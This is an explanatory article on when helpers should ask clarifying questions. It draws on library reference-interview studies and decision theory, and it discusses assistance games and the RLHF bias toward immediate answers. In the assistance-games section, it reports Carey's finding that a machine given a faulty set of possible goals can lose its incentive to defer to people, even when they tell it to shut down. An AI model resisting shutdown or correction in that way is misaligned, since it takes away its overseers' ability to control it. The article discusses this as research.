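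The professionals and nonprofessionals worked in different libraries, which organised the desk differently and perhaps had different amounts of traffic. One of the nonprofessionals also performed as well as any professional. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a library degree makes people better at eliciting the need behind a query, though it is rather stronger evidence about which requests cause difficulty.

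Professionals tried to solve 83 percent of the misspellings, compared with 33 percent for nonprofessionals. A reference book can often correct a misspelled name. When the solution depended mainly on questioning the user, both groups were equally reluctant to begin. The professionals often seemed to realise that something was wrong, but they asked a few perfunctory questions and ignored the investigator's clues. Lack of time explains some of this, since they often worked alone, but it also happened when nobody else was waiting. Halldorsson and Murfin suspected that the professionals habitually pursued a question until they could turn to a book, and stopped if the only way forward was a difficult interview.

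Nonprofessionals succeeded on faulty questions 80 percent of the time when they knew something about the subject and never when they did not. Professionals without such knowledge still solved 31 percent, probably because they knew the reference books better. This makes sense, since staff have no reason to question a request for "a poem by Shelley" unless they know that Shelley did not write it.

Passing the request to an expert did not reliably help either. The nonprofessionals sought help with only six of the questions they could not answer, and two of those attempts succeeded. In one failure, the nonprofessional repeated the user's misleading information to a specialist, who accepted it and did not restart the interview.

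### Probing and checking in Maryland

The largest early test took place in Maryland in 1983, and Gers and Seward published the results in 1985. *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (Dyson, 1999) describes the design from the point of view of the state agency that ran it. Testers asked the same 40 questions, half in person and half by telephone, at each of 60 branches in 22 public library systems, for a total of 2,400. The agency called the questions "moderately difficult".

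Some of these were what Gers and Seward called escalator questions, which start broad and reveal the specific need only if the librarian keeps asking. *Voices from the Other Side* (Bidwell, 2007), a study of New Zealand libraries that also reviews the earlier tests, reports that librarians who established the specific question gave a correct answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for those who did not. Yet librarians negotiated the question in only 49 percent of encounters.

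Much of the large gap between 62 percent and zero comes from the design of the test. When a tester asks for one thing but wants another, a librarian who never discovers what the tester wants can be right only by luck. The result shows that librarians need to ask questions when the need is hidden, but it doesn't measure how often real users hide their needs.

The figures also cannot all describe the same encounters. If librarians negotiated half the questions and answered 62 percent of those correctly but almost none of the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 30 percent. But the survey's other findings imply a rate near 55 percent. Presumably many of the 40 questions were specific from the start, or testers revealed the specific question without much prompting.

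Librarians who asked a closing question, such as "Does this answer your question?", gave correct answers 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not. Only 12 percent of encounters included one. Asking takes a few seconds and can correct a conversation that went wrong at the beginning.

Still, the check probably did not produce the whole 24 points. Librarians will ask it mostly when they have an answer, because it is an odd question to ask after saying that the library has nothing on the subject. Conscientious librarians may also be more likely both to check and to be right. A similar problem affects another of Gers and Seward's comparisons. Librarians who appeared interested in the question were correct 76 percent of the time, and those who showed the least interest were correct 33 percent of the time, but it is also easier for librarians to look interested in a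 question they can answer.

According to Dyson, correct answers were associated with ordinary communication, which the individual librarian controls. They had no association with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the library was or how long the librarian spent on the question.

### Students with questions of their own

A prepared question has a known answer, but the tester has no personal interest in it. The Library Visit Study, at the University of Western Ontario, tried to avoid this problem by having students starting a library degree ask about something that interested them personally, each at a library of their choice. One wanted information about jet lag and was given books on flying a light aircraft. After their visits, the students wrote a step-by-step account and said whether they would go back to the same staff member with another question.

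*The Library Visit Study* (Nilsen, 2004) combines 261 library visits by students from two rounds, one in the early 1990s and the other ending in 2000. Staff conducted a reference interview in 129 visits (49 percent), where even a single question from the librarian counted as an interview. In 37 percent of visits, staff sent the student to a source without finding out whether it was useful, and in 36 percent Nilsen recorded a lack of follow-up. Even so, 65 percent of the students said they would return to the same person.

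In a later round, more advanced students used email and chat services, and only 8 of 40 exchanges included an interview. Clarification was much more common in Radford's chat transcripts, which may be partly because nearly two thirds of the students in this round chose email, where each question can delay the answer by a day.

Bidwell repeated the exercise in 2003 with distance-learning students at the Open Polytechnic of New Zealand. Of 59 students, 11 reported no interview. That would put the rate of interviewing at about 81 percent, far above the Canadian figure, but this is an upper limit. The students chose what to write about, and Bidwell counted only what they clearly stated, so the 11 does not include anyone who had no interview but didn't mention it.

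More interviewing did not make visitors more satisfied, either. Only 48.3 percent were willing to return to the same librarian, and 15.5 percent thought the librarian had completely understood what they wanted. One reason may be that some questions do little to reveal what a visitor needs. A student who wanted the dates of Turlough O'Carolan, an Irish harpist, began by asking whether the library had a music section. The librarian asked, "Do you mean CDs?" and then guessed that the student meant books. The student then had to supply the country, the harpist and the kind of facts required, with almost no help. When another student asked for information about grapes, the librarian asked whether they were for wine, what aspect was of interest and which part of the country the student had in mind, and soon learned that the student wanted to grow table grapes.

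Both conversations contained a reference interview by the usual definition, so studies that record whether the librarian asked a question miss much of what separates a useful conversation from a poor one.

The students were not typical visitors. Many of those in New Zealand had read the Canadian article about jet lag beforehand and deliberately asked a vague question to see whether anyone would probe. Only 66 of 116 eligible students took part, and those with a very good or very bad experience may have been keener to do so. The 48.3 percent is therefore an unreliable estimate of how New Zealand libraries performed, and the study's individual accounts are more useful.

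### The 55 percent rule

In 1986, Hernon and McClure announced the best-known result of covert testing, that library staff correctly answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions (bibliographic questions ask for the details of a publication or where to get it). The result has less to do with unstated needs than its fame suggests, but people soon regularly cited the "55 percent rule" to criticize the profession.

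Hernon and McClure based the 55 percent figure on their own test together with earlier studies, whose rates ran from 50 to 62 percent. Tewell (2010) reviews their test in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Library science students put 15 questions about government documents to each of 26 American libraries, and staff answered 241 of the 390 correctly, or 62 percent. When staff did not answer correctly, they gave wrong information in 64 percent of cases, said they did not know in 20 percent, and in 15 percent claimed that the library did not own a suitable source. They referred the tester elsewhere in only 17 percent of all encounters.

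Critics challenged the rule on several grounds. Hubbertz (2005) pointed out that researchers had often pretested their questions and kept the harder ones. Dropping the questions that everyone gets right produces a middling score almost regardless of how well the librarians perform. Some studies also asked different questions in different libraries to avoid detection, which makes their results hard to compare.

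Saxton and Richardson (2002) objected that the covert tests used small samples and too simple an account of reference work. In a study involving 9,274 people, they collected more than 3,500 genuine enquiries in California and judged that over 90 percent had ended well.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 55 percent, because it includes partially accurate answers and accurate referrals to other agencies. The librarians knew about the study, reported their own enquiries, and left out 15 percent of encounters, quite possibly the less successful ones. They also could not record a need they had failed to notice, a limitation that also applies to the forms Cole collected in 1941. The Californian study is probably a better guide to how staff handle typical questions, while the covert tests are probably a better guide to how they handle moderately hard ones when nobody appears to be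 checking.

Neither percentage is much help, though, in judging how well librarians uncover hidden needs. Childers explains that researchers favoured short, factual, unambiguous questions partly because librarians were unlikely to want to clarify them. Clarification would have made each conversation different and the scores harder to compare. Most of the tests behind the rule were therefore designed to make a reference interview unnecessary. They show how often staff fail to find a fact that someone has clearly asked for, and a librarian who first had to discover the question would have more chances to go wrong.

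### Neutral questioning and the word "why"

While these tests were going on, Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney were teaching librarians a method of asking questions. In *Neutral questioning* (1986), they base it on the idea that people look for information to make sense of something. The librarian asks about the situation the user is in, the gap in their understanding, and what they hope to do once it is filled. A neutral question does not presuppose an answer, so users can describe the matter in their own terms.

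A librarian could have asked Taylor's visitor, who wanted to know whether a certain place existed, about the situation ("What happened that made you want to check?"), the gap ("What would you like to know about the place?") or the intended use ("How are you hoping to use this information?"). Any of these questions might have brought up the rats. A closed question such as "Do you want an atlas?" probably would not have.

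Neutral questions are only one kind of open question. "Can you tell me more?" is open but not neutral in this sense, because it leaves the user to decide what is relevant, and people who have already narrowed their request to fit the catalogue may well answer in the same narrow terms. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, notes that the technique lets users speak freely while the librarian controls the conversation by steering it towards situation, gap and use.

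A question about use also avoids asking "Why do you want this information?", though it often gets the same facts. Dewdney and Michell argue that "why" is ambiguous. A librarian may mean it as a request for background, while the user hears a demand to justify the request, and the reply can be unproductive or even hostile. Someone who asks for books on divorce law might reasonably consider the reason private. Dewdney and Michell recommend either asking neutral questions or giving the context first, such as explaining that the library has both practical guides and textbooks and that the choice depends on the user's purpose. They base their argument on linguistics and philosophy rather than a trial of different wordings, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

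Evidence that open questions work better in general is mixed. In Durrance's covert study, student testers were most willing to return to librarians who began with an open question, though only 27 percent of librarians did. Nordlie's recordings showed no perceivable difference between open and closed questions. Pellegrino (2004), in *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual ("Chat") Reference*, likewise found no correlation between open questions and success in chats at North Carolina State University. However, nearly all of those users seemed satisfied, so much so that Pellegrino had to add a category for "ambiguous success". That left little room for open questions to improve the results.

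### Whether training helps

Librarians who already ask good questions may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. Training trials give better evidence of that effect because the researchers change how some of the librarians ask.

For a 1986 doctoral thesis, Dewdney ran an experiment with 24 librarians from three public libraries in Ontario. Some learned neutral questioning, others learned "microskills", a set of listening and questioning techniques borrowed from counselling, and a control group received no training. Dewdney taped 334 of their conversations with real users, before and after the training, and 236 users filled in a questionnaire.

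After training, the librarians who learned neutral questioning made more use of every skill they had been taught. The microskills group increased its use of two skills, and the control group did not change. Users received significantly more helpful answers from the neutral questioning group than from either other group.

This is the most direct evidence that the technique itself does some good, but the effect was not dramatic. Users gave high ratings from the start, which left little room for improvement. The control group's ratings fell significantly between the two periods for no obvious reason, which may explain part of the advantage. With only 24 librarians in three groups, a good or bad month for a few of them could shift the result. The outcome measure was also the users' opinion, and satisfied users are sometimes wrong about whether they got a correct answer.

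Maryland's trial used covert testers and measured how often librarians answered correctly. After the 1983 survey, the state agency designed a three-day workshop around the behaviours associated with success, and trained more than 200 staff in fourteen library systems. Participants practised on real users' questions, taking turns as librarian, user and observer. Back at work, pairs of colleagues coached each other through what Dyson calls the awkward period, when a new skill does not yet feel natural. The agency then retested the same sixty branches. Trained librarians answered more than 77 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for untrained librarians.

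Dyson attributes the difference to the training. The 17-point gap is large, and the follow-up in the same branches makes the claim plausible. But Dyson does not say that staff were randomly assigned to the workshop, and library systems that volunteered their staff may have been improving anyway. The best-performing library had supervisors who strongly supported the new behaviours. The workshop also taught a whole checklist, so its success cannot be credited to probing in particular.

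Hernon and McClure also trained documents staff and general reference staff, testing them before and after, but Childers reports that the training had no effect. Together, the trials suggest that librarians can learn to ask better questions and that users sometimes benefit, but that not every course works. Dyson considered on-the-job coaching the most important part of Maryland's programme, because librarians never use much of what they learn in workshops when they are back at the desk.

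### What staged questions leave out

Covert tests are good at catching failures that neither the librarian nor the patron would report. Testers can make the same request at sixty branches, which is impossible with a collection of recordings, and can repeat the test after a change in practice. The weakness of these tests is the choice of requests.

Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, compared the usual test questions with what people asked in five academic libraries in northern California. Only 11.3 percent of the real questions were factual and 18 percent were bibliographic. The other 70.7 percent were mostly requests for material on a subject or for help in using the library's sources. A hidden need seems most likely in these requests, and they have no single correct answer for a tester to check. On subject and instructional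 questions, a third of users found some but not all of what they needed, which would not show up if answers were scored only as right or wrong.

Even for a factual question, the researcher must decide what counts as a correct answer. Childers wonders whether a librarian asked for the postal abbreviation for Alaska must specify two capitals without a space or full stop, or whether "a,k" will do. The researcher has to invent a user with particular requirements and score the librarian against them.

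Testers also know the need they are hiding and will reveal it as soon as someone asks the right question. A real user may not be able to explain theirs, and may change their mind on seeing the first book. Some people never get as far as the desk. In Memphis in 1984, Childers had staff send friends to the library with questions of their own. One friend, who wanted a recipe for Mississippi mud cake, looked under "cake" in the card catalogue and eventually left determined never to try the library again.

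Halldorsson and Murfin's experiment also could not detect unnecessary probing, because every indirect question concealed an unstated need. A librarian who asked every visitor "What exactly are you looking for?" would have scored 21 out of 21, even though someone who only wanted to know where the literature books were would not have needed the question. To detect over-asking, the investigators would have had to include some visitors who wanted just what they asked for, and count the questions those visitors had to answer before they got it.

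## When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the reply is likely to improve the result enough to justify the effort of answering. Decision theory has a standard way of working this out.

### The value of a question

Suppose a reader asks for a book on molds. The librarian thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the reader means the fungi and a 0.4 probability that the reader means molds for casting metal. A book on the right subject is worth 1 to the reader and a book on the wrong one is worth 0. The reader would give up a tenth of the benefit of the right book to avoid being asked a question, so asking one subtracts 0.1.

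A librarian who answers without asking should guess fungi, which is right six times in ten and so yields 0.6 on average. If the librarian first asks which subject the reader means, they always fetch the right book. That yields 0.9, after 0.1 is deducted for the question.

The librarian could also fetch one book on each subject. The reader would then certainly have the right one but would have to look at both. If we subtract 0.15 for the extra reading, this option has a value of 0.85, slightly less than asking.

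The calculation for any question has the same parts:

value of a question = average best result after the reply − best result without asking − cost of asking

For the molds, this is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula in the first two terms to requests for images. "Average" means weighting each possible reply by its probability, and "best" means that the helper makes a new choice after hearing the reply. The benefit, which is the first term minus the second, can't be negative as long as the helper understands the reply, because the helper can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

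### Changing the numbers

If the reader has just come from a shelf of books on damp houses, the librarian may put the probability of fungi at 0.95. Answering at once now yields 0.95, while asking still yields 0.90. Asking would inconvenience every such reader to prevent a mistake for only one in twenty.

The balance shifts again if a mistake does harm. Suppose someone tells an assistant to delete "the old report", there are two candidates, and the assistant is 95 percent sure which one the person means. If deleting the right file is worth 1 and deleting the wrong one leaves the person 5 worse off, acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, compared with 0.90 for asking first. The assistant can't act on both meanings, because deleting both files guarantees the mistake.

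People can't always answer the question, either. If the reader with the molds can say which subject they mean only half the time, the librarian has to guess the other half, and asking yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7.

| Situation | Answer at once | Ask first | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
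| Probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, a mistake costs 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | impossible |
| Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, user can answer half the time | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In the last row, asking is still better than guessing, but covering both possibilities is best, as long as the reader can recognise the right book when they see it. People often can, which is a good reason for the librarians' habit of bringing back a sample.

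In all four rows, the helper should ask rather than guess if the chance that the reply prevents a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake, is greater than the loss from asking. For the file, a mistake loses 6 (the difference between 1 and −5), so the expected benefit of asking is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, three times the loss from asking.

Covering every meaning becomes less attractive as the number of meanings grows. If each reading after the first lowers the yield by 0.15, an answer that covers four readings yields 0.55, while a question about four meanings may lower the yield only slightly more than a question about two. For a request like "What is the weather?", which omits the city, an answer can't practically cover every possibility.

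The numbers in these examples are invented. A real helper has to estimate the probabilities from the request, and separately measure how users respond to questions to estimate how much a question burdens them.

### Information gain

One way to choose a question is to pick the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. A question's information gain is how much the reply is expected to reduce the entropy.

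For the molds, a clear reply gains 0.97 bits of information, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are close to even. At 0.95 and 0.05, it gains only 0.29 bits. Information gain doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess, so this figure is the same whether the helper is fetching a book or deleting a file. Yet the question is not worth asking before fetching the book, where its value is −0.05, and is well worth asking before deleting the file, where its value is 0.20.

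A question can yield a full bit of information and still be useless. The programmer who wanted file extensions was equally likely to have been sorting photographs or music. Asking which would settle the matter, but the same command works for both, so the reply could not change the answer.

Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for an image of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. Either answer would clarify the request, but the table probably matters more if the image is for a furniture catalogue.

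Pranav M R and colleagues quantify what matters, starting from a very detailed description of an image. A language model splits the description into separate details and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for importance and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?" A result's score is the weighted share of the checks it passes. When they weighted all the details equally, the scores correlated at 0.985 or above with the importance-weighted scores and ranked every evaluation identically.

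This is not strong evidence that importance hardly matters, because details were removed from the request at random in proportion to their weight. The missing details were therefore disproportionately important, and an assistant had fewer trivial ones to waste questions on. Real users also leave out many details they don't care about.

Some training methods reward a model for information gain, which is easier to calculate than value because nobody has to specify how bad each mistake would be. The two measures agree fairly well if all mistakes are about equally bad and every distinction changes the answer.

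### Questions that lead to better questions

The formula as written covers only the next question, so it can rule out a question that would be worthwhile as part of a series.

Suppose someone wants to connect a laptop to a screen and asks which cable to buy. The laptop and the screen each have one of two kinds of socket, independently and with equal probability. If the sockets match, a plain cable will work, and if they differ, the person needs a converter. A correct answer yields 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. A guess is right half the time, so it yields 0.5 on average. Asking about only one device reduces the yield to 0.4, because the other could still have either socket and the chance of a match is still one half. Asking about both shows which product the person needs and yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

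A helper who judged each question by its immediate effect would ask neither question. Here the helper can ask about both sockets in one message, but often a helper cannot word the second question until the first has been answered. For example, a librarian who learns that a query comes from a teacher can ask to see the assignment, which would be a strange request for someone working on their own project.

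Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because each question has several possible replies and each reply suggests further questions, so the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. Pranav M R and colleagues consider this sequential structure essential to the task, but since it can't be calculated in full, they think a model should learn it from practice conversations.

### From calendar appointments to technical support

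Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied this reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's twelve principles include considering uncertainty about the user's goals (the second) and using dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter (the fifth).

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could set up an appointment in the calendar. It estimated from the text how likely the user was to want one, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. The choice depended on two probability thresholds. As an illustration, suppose a wanted appointment has a value of 1, an unwanted one has a value of −1, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the probability that the user wants the appointment is *p*, then doing nothing yields 0, going ahead yields 2*p* − 1, and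 asking yields *p* − 0.1. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and go ahead when it is above 0.9.

Horvitz also recognised that timing affects how disruptive a question is. The same question is more of a nuisance while someone is still reading the email than a few seconds later, so LookOut adjusted how long it waited before offering to help.

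LookOut had one question to consider. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, dealt with choosing among many. They collected about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in which someone had asked for help with a computer problem, a reader had asked for a missing detail, and the person had supplied it. For a new post, their system took candidate questions from the ten most similar earlier posts and scored each one:

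score of a question = sum, over possible replies, of (probability of the reply × usefulness of the post with that reply added)

They called this the expected value of perfect information, an older term from decision theory for the value of learning a fact before deciding. In one of their examples, a person has trouble installing a program on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Asking about the make of the wifi card would be pointless because no reply would help. Asking whether the person has one exact release with one exact kernel (the core of the operating system) would help if the reply were yes, but it will probably be no, which would rule out very little. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is better because any likely reply is useful.

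The system was trained to score usefulness by distinguishing the reply a person had actually added to a post from replies to other questions. It therefore learned what people on these sites tended to ask for and supply, which is a reasonable guide to what helps, but nobody checked whether the added detail led to a solution. The score also leaves out the burden of answering. This makes little difference when comparing questions that are about equally easy to answer, but it means the score can't be used to decide whether any of them should be asked.

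### Assistance games

In an assistance game, asking is one of many things a helper can do while working for someone whose goal it does not fully know. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine play the game and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

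A question takes time and achieves nothing directly, but the reply may lead to better actions later. A machine that plans well asks when this improvement outweighs the delay, so it needs no separate rule for when to ask. The person also has a reason to be informative. Someone who knows that the machine is learning may exaggerate a demonstration to make the goal clear, even if this takes longer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this to permission. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth 1 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −1. Acting yields 0.2 on average and doing nothing yields 0. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields 0.6 on average. The machine gains by deferring because it is uncertain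 and the person knows better. If the person decides wrongly 40 percent of the time, for good and bad actions alike, deferring yields only 0.2, the same as acting without asking.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with systems that learn what a person wants before starting work. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person, who is busy, wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The robot can make the dough, which every pie needs, and find out about the filling later. In another, the robot may find worms in the apples and doesn't know whether the person wants the bad ones put in the rubbish or the compost. If it can ask at any time, it asks only when it finds a worm, but if it must learn all the preferences in advance, it has to ask every time or guess. If one batch in ten has worms, a robot that asks in advance will,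 on average, ask ten times for each time it needs the answer.

A helper who starts work before asking can ask a better question, because the work has narrowed what is uncertain. Nordlie's recordings of library conversations fit this pattern, since the librarian and the user did much of their clarifying at the shelves.

These kitchens were tiny, and for years researchers could solve assistance games only in such simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) uses a much larger one, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft and an assistant helps without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person has in mind. The system extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. It adds a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and which actions will be rewarded, so that the search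 can account for uncertainty about the design. AssistanceZero outperformed standard reinforcement learning and imitation of human helpers, and in a study with real players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

The assistant infers the design from where the person places and removes blocks, without asking about it. The result is good evidence that a machine can plan around an uncertain goal on a large scale, but only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because watching is of little use when a person has only typed one sentence. A building also has a definite finished form, whereas nobody can list the possible purposes behind a request for advice.

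### Taking a request at face value

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who had also worked as a reference librarian, held that people need a piece of information only if they would make a worse decision without it, according to Howard White's *Patrick Wilson* (2019). A need in this sense is a fact about means and ends, unlike a want, which is a psychological state. People may be unaware of what they need. In one example, somebody believes that their bank balance is at least $150 when their check for $175 has just bounced. The news bears on their concerns whether or not they ask for it.

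In *The Face Value Rule in Reference Work* (1986), Wilson argued for restraint in interviewing, even though people can be wrong about what they need. Morgenstern (2009) quotes the article's two main rules in *Journal Article Review*, a library student's comparison of it with an article by Catherine Ross.

1. People who ask for information want that information. In Wilson's words, "information requested is information wanted".
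2. The wording may still leave it unclear what they want. The librarian should then ask, but only to clarify the request.
3. A request for a book or other source is different, because people usually want a source for what they expect to find in it, and they want that for some further purpose. Wilson called this the Purpose Rule.
4. The source may be a poor choice for the purpose. But the librarian should inquire into the purpose only with "special reason to suspect ignorance or incompetence about sources".
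5. People may have good reasons for keeping their purpose private, and a librarian who insists on knowing it may put them off.

The librarian should therefore normally answer the request as stated, and needs a reason to probe further.

Wilson also distinguishes between a consultant, who knows a body of writing from the inside and can say what would suit a particular purpose, and an aid, who can find things by following instructions. White explains that Wilson thought of librarians mostly as aids, because they cannot be experts in everything. A librarian who learns that someone wants to understand a medical diagnosis, but can't judge which of six books explains it best, gains little from the answer. Someone who knew the subject better could do more with the same reply, and so would have a better reason to ask.

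Catherine Ross took nearly the opposite position in a 2003 article, writing in its title that the reference interview is needed in "Every (Well, Almost Every)" transaction. Her argument works as a reply to Wilson, though she probably did not intend it as one. *References at Its Core* (2003) reports her views on the interview as part of a programme at the American Library Association's 2002 conference, for which librarians had written papers in advance.

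According to Morgenstern's summary, Ross accepted that some people ask for exactly what they need, but cited Dewdney and Michell's figure that about 40 percent do not. A librarian cannot assume that a given person is asking for what they need, so every transaction should give the user a chance to clarify. Ross also thought that being busy was no excuse for skipping the interview, because it saves the time a librarian would spend looking for the wrong thing.

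The 40 percent figure happens to match the molds example. Suppose a success is worth 1, taking requests at face value succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a question always reveals the need but subtracts 0.1. Asking everybody then yields 0.9 per request, compared with 0.6 for asking nobody. Asking everybody is better whenever more than 10 percent of requests would otherwise go wrong. If a question takes thirty seconds and a wasted search takes ten minutes, asking also saves time overall as long as it prevents a wasted search more than once in twenty requests.

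Wilson and Ross disagree partly about how often a query differs from the need behind it, and the rates found in the library studies vary widely. Ross's case for asking looks strong for the topical conversations that Nordlie recorded, but weak for a desk where most people want a stapler or the opening hours. It also assumes that asking reveals the need, yet many of the librarians in the covert tests asked something and still did not discover it.

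Ross also complained about how librarians end conversations. Some hand over a slip of paper with a shelf number and send the user away, or leave the desk to look for something and never return. A wrong guess does little harm if the librarian is still there to correct it, but it may waste the whole visit if the user has been sent to another floor. A librarian who follows Wilson's rule should therefore make it especially easy for the user to come back.

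### Privacy, autonomy and people who mean what they say

A reader asking about divorce law may want to keep the reason private, so a question about purpose might reduce the value of the exchange by 0.5 instead of 0.1. Asking then yields 0.5, so guessing is better if the librarian's best guess is right 60 percent of the time. Covering both possibilities, for example with a practical guide and a legal textbook, is better still because it yields 0.85 and the reader doesn't have to disclose anything.

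Wilson was right that such drawbacks exist, but they depend on the question. A librarian can ask "Would you like a practical guide or a legal textbook?" and learn what to fetch without asking about anyone's marriage. Ross's policy would be much less intrusive if it meant questions of this kind. But they work only when the librarian already knows the options. A question about purpose is most useful when the librarian doesn't know them, and the librarian can then follow Dewdney and Michell and first explain why the answer matters.

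A helper can also undermine the user's autonomy. The value of a question depends on what the result is worth to the user, but a helper can easily substitute their own judgment of what is good for the user. Wilson's idea of need encourages this, since it allows that a well-informed outsider may know what a person needs better than that person does. The face value rule guards against it by requiring the librarian to go by what the person wants.

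Following the rule strictly can also leave people with less control. The user who asked for the last three characters of a filename would have chosen differently if they had known that some extensions have four letters. Telling them this and letting them pick a command respects their choice better than silently obeying or silently giving them something else. The rule is less literal than its name suggests. Wilson's fourth premise seems to permit such a reply, or something close to it, because the odd request was a special reason to suspect a mistake.

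Some people have no purpose beyond the question they ask. Wilson distinguished concerns, where a person cares how things stand and may have to act, from interests, where they are just curious. Someone who likes film noir and asks for a history of it may have no decision to make. Asking why they want it will either puzzle them or lead them to invent a reason that sends the search in the wrong direction.

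Asking everybody is wasteful when most people have simple requests. Suppose 95 percent of the requests at a library desk are simple, and a literal answer to them is right 98 percent of the time. The other 5 percent are difficult, and a literal answer is right half the time. Never asking yields about 0.96, and always asking yields 0.90. A librarian who asks only about the difficult requests does best, at about 0.98. The gain over never asking is small on average, but for people with difficult requests the yield rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

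This selective policy is close to what Wilson recommended, and to what Ross's "almost" allows. But it depends on recognising which requests are difficult. The chat user who typed "diving classes" and meant driving classes gave the librarian no reason to suspect a mistake. The librarian would have missed the error by following Wilson's rule, but might have caught it by following Ross's.

### When the need is not on the list

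The calculation covers only the meanings the helper has thought of. Suppose one in five people who ask about molds wants something other than fungi or metal casting, such as making chocolates. A librarian who hasn't considered this expects a choice between the two subjects to yield 0.9. If the people who want something else politely pick the nearer option, it yields 0.7. If they say "neither" and explain, which subtracts a further 0.1 in their cases, it yields 0.88. An open question, or a closed one that makes it easy to say "neither", protects against an incomplete list of meanings.

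In this example the librarian at least asks. The error is worse when the helper has thought of only one meaning, because the best result without asking then appears to be 1, no reply could improve on it, and the value of any question comes out as −0.1. Misstated requests, such as the one from Taylor's visitor with the place name, tend to seem to have only one meaning. A helper who follows the calculation will therefore not ask in some of the cases where a question would help most.

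Assistance games have the same weakness. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed cases in which the designers gave the machine a faulty set of possible goals. The machine could then assign high probability to the wrong goal and lose its incentive to defer to people, even when they told it to shut down.

Another difficulty arises when the person has not yet decided what they need. The manager who could not say what they wanted on the Henderson account had no settled meaning for a colleague to assign probabilities to. A question might help such a person decide, but the formula leaves out that benefit because it counts only what the helper learns.

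One partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of", based on how often similar requests have turned out to mean something unexpected. If asking an open question reduces the value of the exchange by 0.1 and reliably reveals the need, it is worth asking once that probability exceeds 10 percent. Some library estimates are above 10 percent and others below, so a helper would need figures for its own users and kinds of request.

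A check that takes less effort is worth making even when it is less likely to help. The burden of asking "Does this answer your question?" after giving the answer might be only 0.02, in which case asking would be worthwhile if it led to a correction for more than one person in fifty. But the check works only if the person can tell that the answer is wrong, and the programmer with the three-character command might well have said yes.

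## Why single-turn preference data favour an immediate answer

Single-turn preference data, which developers commonly use for RLHF, record which of two replies to a message someone judged better, but not the conversation that would have followed. A clarifying question helps only after the user has replied to it, and the data end before then. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this is why assistants so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. Much of the evidence for this explanation is still indirect.

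### What the rater sees

Suppose someone asks an assistant for an introduction to molds, and the developer collects two replies. One is a clear page about fungi. The other is "Do you mean the fungi, or molds for casting metal?" A rater reads the message and both replies, then marks the better one.

The rater can read and check the page about fungi, whereas the assistant's question contains no information about molds. To give the question proper credit, the rater would have to imagine the user's answer and the assistant's next reply, then compare that reply with the page. The rater also can't know whether the assistant would use the answer well, but can immediately see the extra effort for the user.

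The rater is often not the person who wrote the message. A rater who takes "mould" to mean only fungus will think an answer about fungi is good and a clarifying question is needless. If the writer wanted to cast metal, they would have preferred the question, because the answer would be useless to them.

If answers usually beat questions in these judgments, RLHF will train the assistant to answer, even when a new request badly needs a question.

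### Why foresight is not enough

Even raters who could foresee the rest of the conversation might not fix the problem. The molds example illustrates why, using invented numbers.

Suppose the raters are the users themselves and know exactly what each reply would lead to. As before, 60 percent want information about fungi and 40 percent about metal casting, the right information is worth 1, and having to answer a clarifying question subtracts 0.1.

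| | Wants fungi (60%) | Wants metal casting (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about fungi | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reply this person prefers | Answer | Question | |

Asking about the need first is much better on average, but the people who want fungi would still prefer an immediate answer. Because they are the majority, single-turn preference data favour answering immediately.

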